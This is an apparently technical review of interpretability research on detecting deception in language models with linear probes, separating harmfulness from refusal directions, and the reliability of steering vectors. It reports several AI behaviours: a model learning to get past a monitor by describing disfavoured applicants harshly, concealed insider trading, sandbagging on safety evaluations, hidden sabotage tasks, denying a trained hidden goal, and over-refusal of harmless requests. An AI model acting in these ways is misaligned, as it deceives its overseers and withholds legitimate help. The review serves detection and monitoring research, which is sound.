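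Smith and colleagues use animals to show why intent is hard to label. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. Both behaviours mislead someone, but only the poker player is deceiving strategically.

With models, too, it can be unclear whether deception is planned. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just picked up a habit of describing some people harshly.

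Role-play adds to the problem. Developers train chat models to be honest, so researchers usually get a model to deceive by putting it in a story or telling it to lie. The model may then only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may be sincere.

To separate these cases, researchers have to vary the information the model has about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes to match, for every behaviour they want to label. In most datasets, intent changes only together with an instruction, an incentive or a fictional setting, so the data lack support variability. Many researchers therefore label knowing falsehoods instead, which are statements that contradict the model's answers when it has no reason to lie.

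### A probe for the instruction to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to capture intent using pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe as follows:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
2. Insert it as the model's reply to two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "deceptive" instead of "honest".
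3. Ignore the last five tokens of the reply, so that it usually stops before it becomes true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that uses the activations of the remaining tokens to tell which prompt came before them.

The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations. Both prompts also contain the word "pretend", so role-play alone doesn't reveal the label.

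Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96, although the extraction set contained only simple facts.

However, the probe also flagged some completely honest replies. In follow-up work, other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, so they may partly separate factual recall from creative writing. The extraction set contained no stories, so it did not constrain how the probe would score them. A probe with this weakness can still get a high AUROC on insider trading, because that score only measures how well it separates deceptive from honest replies within that scenario.

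### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues studied whether a better instruction pair could make such a probe more general. They used a language model to write pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery, with many variations in wording. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 on average |
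| One pair for all datasets | 0.721 on average |
| Best kind of deception for each dataset | 0.797 on average |
| Fitted on part of the dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The best single probe gained 0.032 over the original, while matching a probe to each dataset gained 0.108. Matching helped on every dataset, but by very different amounts. When the model lied about well-known facts under pressure, the original probe scored 0.374, below chance, and the probe from the pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. When a prompt told the model to convince a user of something false, the original probe scored 0.984 and matching added only 0.001.

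The choice of instruction pair affected AUROC far more than any other factor tested. Across 2,000 probes, it explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma probes covered only three layers. Still, the result makes sense because the same facts follow both prompts and so largely cancel out, while the instruction pair determines which concepts change.

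The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. Even among 16 equally good probes, one would score highest by luck. Luck has a larger effect in small datasets, and one of these had only 54 examples.

Two checks suggest that luck explains only part of the gain. One check split each dataset in half. The probe that did best on the first half was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This shows that some probes suit a dataset better than others, but finding them still took labelled examples from that dataset.

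The other check was closer to real use. Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each kind of deception and tested the probe written for that kind. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, though not reliably. It also helped that the prompts had asked for each kind explicitly, and a real deployment might not offer such a clear match.

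This doesn't prove there are 16 separate deception directions. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with each other at about 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues sorted the 16 probes into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for inventing evidence.

The results also don't rule out a general direction. The single probe in the table came from one instruction pair, which was chosen using examples from three datasets. No probe was fitted on all the kinds of deception together, although researchers used that approach to find a general direction for truth.

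### A better direction in the same activations

When a probe fails on a new kind of deception, the activations may lack the information needed to detect it, or the probe may be using the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a probe on role-play deception and tried it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm and 0.706 on Report, both insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset.

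They then computed the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Probes fitted directly on the three target datasets, using only the first 100 components, reached 0.87 to 0.95. The information was therefore available in these components, but the role-play probe had not used it well.

To find out whether role-play examples could ever give a good direction, Yoo and Skapars selected components one at a time:

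1. Start with no components.
2. Add each remaining component in turn, fit a probe on the role-play examples using only the current selection, and measure its AUROC on labelled target examples.
3. Keep the component that helps most.
4. Repeat until no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

This took 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target, and raised the AUROC by 0.22 on Report and 0.23 on sandbagging. In the con-man example, the role-play set gives the direction (1, 1), and dropping the second coordinate leaves (1, 0).

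Yoo and Skapars fitted the probe's weights to the role-play labels, but they used the target labels to choose which components it could use. That choice can help a lot, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components from 100. They measured the final scores on held-out target examples, so the gains are not just overfitting to individual examples, but the selection may still favour cues specific to the target dataset. The result shows that a suitable direction exists, but it doesn't show that someone with only role-play examples could find it.

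Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target labels. Neither taking the components with the most variance nor taking those with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked on the two difficult targets. Using a language model to choose them worked better. For each component, the model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs.

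| Components available to the role-play probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's ratings closed 78% of the gap on Report but only 25% on sandbagging. They added outside knowledge about which differences relate to deception, much as a researcher does by adding counterexamples. They worked best where the target was fairly close to the role-play examples.

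So in this model, most of the failure came from a poorly chosen direction. Natarajan and colleagues' results support the same explanation, since probes fitted on each dataset were nearly perfect. However, such probes can exploit any cue that separates that dataset's labels, so their scores may overstate how much information about deception itself the activations contain.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

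A monitor mainly has to catch spontaneous deception, which nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared it with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt contained a true fact and a question about it. Prompts in the instructed set also told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). Prompts in the spontaneous set gave the model a reason to deceive instead of an instruction, and another language model labelled the replies.

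The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. We would expect a value near 0.5 if each direction were an equal mixture of a shared deception component and a component specific to the setting. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. When Luikham removed the direction that distinguishes the settings, the similarity rose.

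Probes fitted on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probes fitted on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made the probe rely less on features of one setting. The design of the two sets could also explain the difference. A probe can get every label right in the instructed set by detecting the instruction, but similar prompts in the spontaneous set led to both honest and deceptive replies, so the prompt is much less informative about the label.

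Distinguishing kinds of deception was harder. A classifier fitted on instructed replies correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications.

The instructed directions were usually better for steering. The table shows how deceptive a language model rated the replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
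|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to deceive | Fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Reason to deceive | Omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Told to be honest | Omission | 1 | 82 | 81 |

Probes generally detected deception better on the tokens of the reply, but the best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe fitted on the spontaneous set had an AUROC of only 0.604. One possible reason is that Luikham scaled every steering vector to the same length, so an average difference between honest and deceptive cases that was too small to classify individual replies could still give a useful steering direction. The instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular at this token (cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01), yet both could steer the model.

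Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, also found that a good probe can be a weak steering vector. They had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference in average activations as a persona direction. In 27 scenarios that gave the model a reason to hide a fact, adding this direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the direction of a probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions reduced it by only 0.09, which could be chance. The steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the persona direction may change speaking style as much as intent.

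### Adding more kinds of deception

The results so far suggest fitting a probe on many kinds of deception at once, but early tests of this were mixed. Moustafa and colleagues fitted probes for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The probe fitted on the mixture never performed best. But the three kinds came from a single source and none closely resembled the test lies, so the mixture may have lacked the variety that mattered.

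Al Zami and colleagues found more benefit from combining whole datasets. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on one of six datasets had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset but only 0.732 on the others. Probes fitted on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the one left out. Combining datasets also adds examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to variety.

Asking the characters more varied questions did not improve the persona direction, even though the questions covered different kinds of deception. The original 30 questions all asked for workplace advice. Adding 30 similar questions gave an average AUROC of 0.904 on five datasets, and adding 30 varied ones typically gave 0.890. The varied questions differed in the type of manipulation, the deceiver, the topic and the format, but the characters stayed the same.

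Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled about 163,000 conversations from 28 sources, which they call families. To separate the effect of more kinds of data from the effect of more examples, they fitted probes for Qwen3.5-397B on 1 to 28 families while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task and, in half the runs, is also told to carry out a hidden one.

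Adding more families helped only a little. With 6,000 examples, using several families instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 in the comparisons with a clear gain. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 families to 28 changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. Larger training sets helped more consistently, with no clear sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples.

This seems to contradict the truth experiments, where adding tasks helped much more than adding examples. A likely reason is the variety within each family. In 19 of the 28 families, a conversation ends with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer can be honest or deceptive, and the reply can be "Yes" or "No", in any combination. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so neither the reply nor the earlier deception is enough to predict the label. A single family can therefore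 remove the correlations that mislead a probe. The experiment also can't test training on 39,000 examples from one family, because no family is that large.

Hollinsworth and colleagues aimed to detect knowing falsehoods, not intent. To apply this to sabotage, they followed each of the agent's steps with a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". If the agent was working on a hidden task, "No" was false, whether or not it had any strategy.

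In Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The strongest probes combined many layers and tokens, so they were not single directions. An average of linear probes from several layers did almost as well in Qwen and in Nemotron-3 Ultra, but in Kimi K3 it scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the more complex probes. A linear direction may therefore be nearly enough to detect deception in some large models but not in others. The agents had instructions to pursue the hidden tasks, so the test does not cover deception that arises spontaneously.

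### Separating lies from what accompanies them

Reversing the usual correlations is a more direct way to find out what a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests that do this. In one, a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Another test made the false answer more likely, and the third made it agree with the beliefs of a character the model was playing.

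Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests, and many responded to cues such as whether the reply obeyed its instructions. This may explain a false alarm that Natarajan and colleagues noticed. Their original probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, a role that called for hiding the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with the instructions, and it passed all three tests. The right counterexamples can improve a probe more than many similar examples, although these directly targeted one of the cues in the tests.

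The wording of a lie is another such cue. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Moustafa and colleagues found that most of their probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on this dataset, far below chance. Nearly all the lies are denials, while most honest answers claim knowledge. A rule that flags every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B without using any activations.

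Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona directions scored about 0.72, no better than the best random directions. A different direction scored 0.793. The researchers found it by inserting the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then subtracting the averages. This method also worked in a Mistral model and narrowly in a Qwen model, but not in a Gemma model, where there were only 34 lies. Although the replies were identical, the questions differed, so the direction may partly detect the kind of question.

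Hollinsworth and colleagues kept even more of the context the same. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny having this goal. The model behaved normally with free customers. One line of the prompt specified the customer type. For enterprise customers, their probe separated denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC was only 0.745 for free customers, where the denial was arguably true, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials.

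So the probe seems to follow what the model treats as true in its current role. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this correct. von Klinski and colleagues want the opposite. They count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, even if the model is playing a character who would believe it, such as a flat-earther. No single direction can meet both standards when they classify a reply differently.

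## Whether harmfulness can be separated from refusal

Researchers can label harmfulness and refusal independently, whereas a model's intent to deceive is hard to label. People can judge whether a request is harmful, and the output shows whether the model refused it. The two usually occur together because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one break this correlation.

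| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usual: it declines to write a scam email | Unusual: it writes the scam email |
| Harmless request | Unusual: it declines to translate a line from a crime novel | Usual: it translates a recipe |

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests that the model answers from the average for harmful requests that it refuses captures differences in both harmfulness and refusal. The unusual cases, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, can each be compared with answered harmless requests. The first comparison changes only harmfulness, and the second changes only refusal. Together, they give the two concepts support variability.

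In real examples, features other than harmfulness and refusal can also change. A harmless request that a model refuses often contains alarming words, and a harmful one that it answers may be milder than most.

### One contrast for two concepts

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Its extraction set had 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and typically answer harmless ones, so almost all the examples were either harmful and refused or harmless and answered. Harmfulness and refusal were therefore almost perfectly correlated.

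Chat software adds fixed tokens after each instruction to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference of means at each of these tokens in every layer, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the vector that best controlled refusal. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and other interventions along the same direction can weaken their refusals of harmful ones.

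Choosing the vector by its effect on refusal adds information beyond the contrast, but the vector could still represent harmfulness, because a model that classified a harmless request as harmful would also refuse it. In one example, a steered Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or the model may have started to refuse and then added a typical reason.

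### The same prompts at two tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what activations represent in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. It uses activations from two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each token, it tests whether harmful instructions the model accepted, and harmless ones it refused, are closer to the group of refused harmful instructions or the group of accepted harmless ones.

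| Token | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused | Grouping follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, answered | Harmfulness |
| Last token of the prompt | Closer to harmless, answered | Closer to harmful, refused | Refusal |

This shows which concept has the larger effect at each token, but the other concept may still be present. Suppose harmfulness moves activations by h along one axis and refusal moves them by r along a perpendicular axis. A harmful request that the model answers is then at (h, 0), which is r away from the harmful, refused group at (h, r) and h away from the harmless, answered group at (0, 0). If h is larger than r, the request is closer to the harmful group, so it is grouped by harmfulness. With h = 1 and r = 0.8, the difference between the means of these two groups is (1, 0.8), 39 degrees from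 the harmfulness axis.

*HARC* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues derived the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, changing only the token at which they read the model's activations. They used the unusual cases, harmful prompts the model accepted and harmless prompts it refused, to interpret the directions but not to fit them.

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. But a single concept can have different directions at different token positions, as truth did in different prompt formats. Showing that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model therefore also requires testing what each direction does.

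### Asking the model about harm

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by refusal rates. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No".

Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, because if both only produced refusals, neither should have produced "Certainly".

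This result is weaker evidence that the second direction represents refusal as a concept. In the slides' example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". A reader of an online post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected in a comment that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may simply elicit words associated with refusal. They added that when the model is not told to choose between two words, steering has mixed results, and the model sometimes declines.

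Later replications have been mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adding a harmfulness direction changed 33% of the replies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 23% in the first attempt but none in a stricter test, which fixed the size of the steering vector and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones.

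Reblitz-Richardson also compared the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, because the two contrasts used overlapping prompts. Taking the directions from different tokens can therefore separate them when overlapping prompts would otherwise make them almost identical.

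*Knowing without Acting* (2026) also reports separate axes for recognising harm and refusing. Strengthening the recognition axis made models interpret ambiguous requests as toxic without increasing refusals. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, however, steering along the harmfulness direction increased refusals. Their direction may partly represent refusal, or recognising harm may lead to refusal only for some kinds of request.

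The harmfulness signal seems useful for monitoring even if its direction is impure. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by their activations at the end of the instruction. On harmful requests that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little when further training altered which requests the model refused.

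A detector could still rely on alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked for this with XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with harmful counterparts. On a version with closely matched wording, a probe that used only the wording performed barely above chance (AUROC 0.54). Probes on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, could still detect harmfulness, so they must have used more than the wording.

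### When models refuse harmless requests

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared two contrasts in Llama-3.1-8B. The usual contrast subtracted the model's representations of harmless requests it answered from those of harmful requests it refused. The other used refused harmless requests in place of the harmful ones, which should leave mainly refusal. The requests included harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as translating a question about a dangerous chemical.

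The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, probably because the second contrast did not isolate refusal. Its direction differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and refused harmless requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task. If the second contrast had isolated refusal, and harmfulness and refusal were perpendicular, the similarity would mean that harmfulness contributed about 2.2 times as much as refusal to the usual direction.

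Wording was a problem here as well. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of refused request perfectly from the first layer. Little processing has happened by that point, so Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected differences between the source datasets.

A model can also refuse a harmless request because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used such cases to build 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in a similar form. Each set has an unanswerable prompt, such as a request for an invented person's phone number, a sensitive prompt, such as a request for a real private person's phone number, and a closely matched version of each that the model should answer. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended.

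The average shifts for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. If each shift combines a shared part with a perpendicular part of its own, as may also be true of the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, a similarity of 0.75 would make the shared part about 1.7 times as long as each separate part. This ratio is probably an upper estimate, because Son and colleagues chose the layer where the similarity was highest.

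Probes transferred unevenly despite this overlap. Those fitted on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those fitted on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. The knowledge probes may also have learned to detect invented names, which would not help with safety refusals about real but sensitive targets. A badly placed cut-off could also explain some of the lower accuracy, since accuracy depends on both the cut-off and the direction.

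The reasons for refusing became clearer in the last layers, where the direction from safety refusals to knowledge refusals separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what information is currently available. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

### Several directions that control refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 11 sets of prompts. These included hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. For each set, they subtracted the model's average activation on 32 harmless prompts from its average activation on 32 prompts that called for refusal. They took the activations near the end of the prompt, before the model's reply.

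In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, yet steering with any of them had a similar effect. Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50 of the 100 harmful prompts and 50 of the 100 harmless ones. With strong steering, it refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction.

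Such a high strength leaves little room for differences, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths. The directions mainly affected how the model refused. A direction from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was an AI, while directions from harmful requests led it to raise moral or legal objections.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions without subtracting averages. They adjusted a random vector until it controlled refusal while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. They used harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, and tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

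They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region is a cone, and each direction in it has the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are perpendicular edges and no λ is negative. With edges (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone also contains (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction between them. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The least effective samples became worse as they added dimensions, though larger Qwen models could support more.

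Even for a fixed model, layer and data, infinitely many directions can control refusal. As with truth, choosing one takes an additional rule, such as picking the one with the smallest side effects. Two refusal directions can also be perpendicular to each other, so the cosine similarity of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 is weaker evidence that the two concepts are separate. The experiments that asked models about harm provide stronger evidence.

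A model that applies a single rule for refusing can still have a cone of refusal directions. For example, a later layer might trigger a refusal when the sum of two numbers is high enough, so adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) would make refusal more likely. One edge of the cone could also represent harmfulness and another refusal, since adding either can make a model refuse. Asking the model about harm while steering along each edge would help distinguish these cases.

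Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions were independent. Intervening on one often changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so being perpendicular at one layer did not guarantee independence. They then searched for pairs in which intervening on either direction left the other nearly unchanged throughout the network, and found several.

They interpret these as separate mechanisms. But the two numbers in the example could also be independent in this sense and still contribute to the same rule. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they generated using the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

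### Harmfulness before refusal training

Base models offer another way to separate the concepts, because they have not yet had refusal training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models. The chat versions had a stronger refusal signal that was more specific to harmful prompts.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar difference in OLMo-3-7B. The base model's direction separating refused from answered requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. Unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.012, so the base model had a weak early version of the refusal direction. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late checkpoints in the base model's training, which suggests that post-training created most of the final refusal direction.

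The pretraining corpus may explain why harmfulness can be separated from refusal. News reports, novels and court records describe harm in many contexts without refusal, whereas post-training repeatedly pairs harmful requests with refusals. A harmfulness direction could therefore form before harm and refusal become strongly correlated. The separation isn't complete, however, since Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base models also refuse some requests.

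Post-training may also change how the model uses the concept of harmfulness. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, steering the finished chat model with harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, while steering it with directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger effect.

### Whether harmfulness is one concept

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues likewise found that directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. But their extraction sets varied harmfulness and refusal together, so the similarity may come from either concept.

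Directions for different categories of harm can differ and still share a general harmfulness component. Suppose each category moves activations by a shared vector plus a category-specific one, and all these vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The direction for one category then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared vector. Averaging the directions for ten categories raises this to 0.95, because averaging shrinks the category-specific part but not the shared part. Adding more examples of fraud alone would leave it at 0.71.

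Harmfulness may also overlap with moral wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests, using between one and 16 directions associated with moral content. As the number of directions grew, the share of the full effect on moral judgement rose from 5% to 66%. For refusal, the share levelled off at about 24%, close to the effect of copying a single harm direction.

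This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrower signal than moral judgement does. However, the test used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test found almost equal shares for refusal (85%) and moral judgement (79%). The relation between harmfulness and refusal therefore probably varies between models.

A reasoning model can behave in different ways while it works through a harmful request. *HarmThoughts* (2026) found distinct directions in four models for such behaviours, including acknowledging a risk and suppressing a refusal. These directions represent ways of responding to harm, so they don't show that the models have a separate concept for each type of harm.

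There is some evidence that languages share a signal for harmfulness. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. A probe could identify a prompt's language almost perfectly in the first layer but only 40% of the time in a middle layer, where guessing would give 17%. The researchers conclude that the middle layers detect harm in a way that is shared across languages, although the signal was stronger in English. But weaker information about language doesn't by itself prove that the harm directions match. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This change was largest in late layers, while harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to separate in the middle ones.

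Languages may also share a direction for refusal itself, as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues. The paper measured refusal by the probability of typical opening words, such as "Sorry" in English, and identified separate sets of words for other languages. A shared direction is therefore unlikely to represent just one English phrase, but it could still represent the start of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

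## Whether a steering vector is unique and reliable

Many different directions can make a model refuse, so a vector that changes behaviour as intended is not necessarily the model's own direction for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that no amount of behavioural data could single out one steering vector. Their proof has a gap and some of their measurements count against the claim, but a weaker version of it holds. Steering vectors are also less reliable than their average effects suggest. In one set of multiple-choice tests, steering shifted about a third of the answers in the opposite direction to the one intended.

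### The null-space argument

Steering at a middle layer affects the output only through the layers that follow. Write o(h) for the logits of all possible next tokens when the steered layer has activation h. For a small push with a steering vector v at strength a,

o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·J(x)v

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix of rates of change for the prompt x. It has a row for each token and a column for each number in the activation, and each entry says how fast that token's logit rises as that number rises.

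Suppose a direction u has no effect on the later layers, so J(x)u = 0. Then J(x)(v + cu) = J(x)v for any number c, and steering with v + cu has the same effect as steering with v. Directions like u make up the null space of J(x). If there are any, infinitely many vectors that point in different directions have the same steering effect, and we cannot tell from the model's behaviour which of them matches the concept.

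Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 contrastive pairs at a middle layer. They added random vectors perpendicular to it and used classifiers to score the steered texts for the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

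With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A second test with 50 random vectors gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, and seven of the ten were below 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath also replaced the steering vector with the axis along which the activations varied most. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. This last test compares two steered texts with each other, not with unsteered text, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also give a small d.

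### Ignored on one prompt or on every prompt

Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof uses a single Jacobian, but the Jacobian depends on the prompt. By their definition, two steering vectors are equivalent only if they give the same outputs on all prompts. A vector can therefore be changed and remain equivalent only along directions that don't affect the model's output on any prompt.

Suppose activations have three numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, and two prompts have these Jacobians, with a semicolon between rows:

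J(x₁) = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

J(x₂) = [1 0 0; 0 0 1]

On the first prompt, the third number has no effect, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both change the logits by (1, 0). On the second prompt, they change the logits by (1, 0) and (1, 5), so the two vectors can be distinguished. The direction (0, 1, 0) has no effect on the second prompt, but it changes the logits on the first, so the two prompts together leave no direction free. If J(x₂) were [1 0 0; 0 3 0] instead, the third number would stay free. Adding a prompt can therefore shrink the set of free directions or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it.

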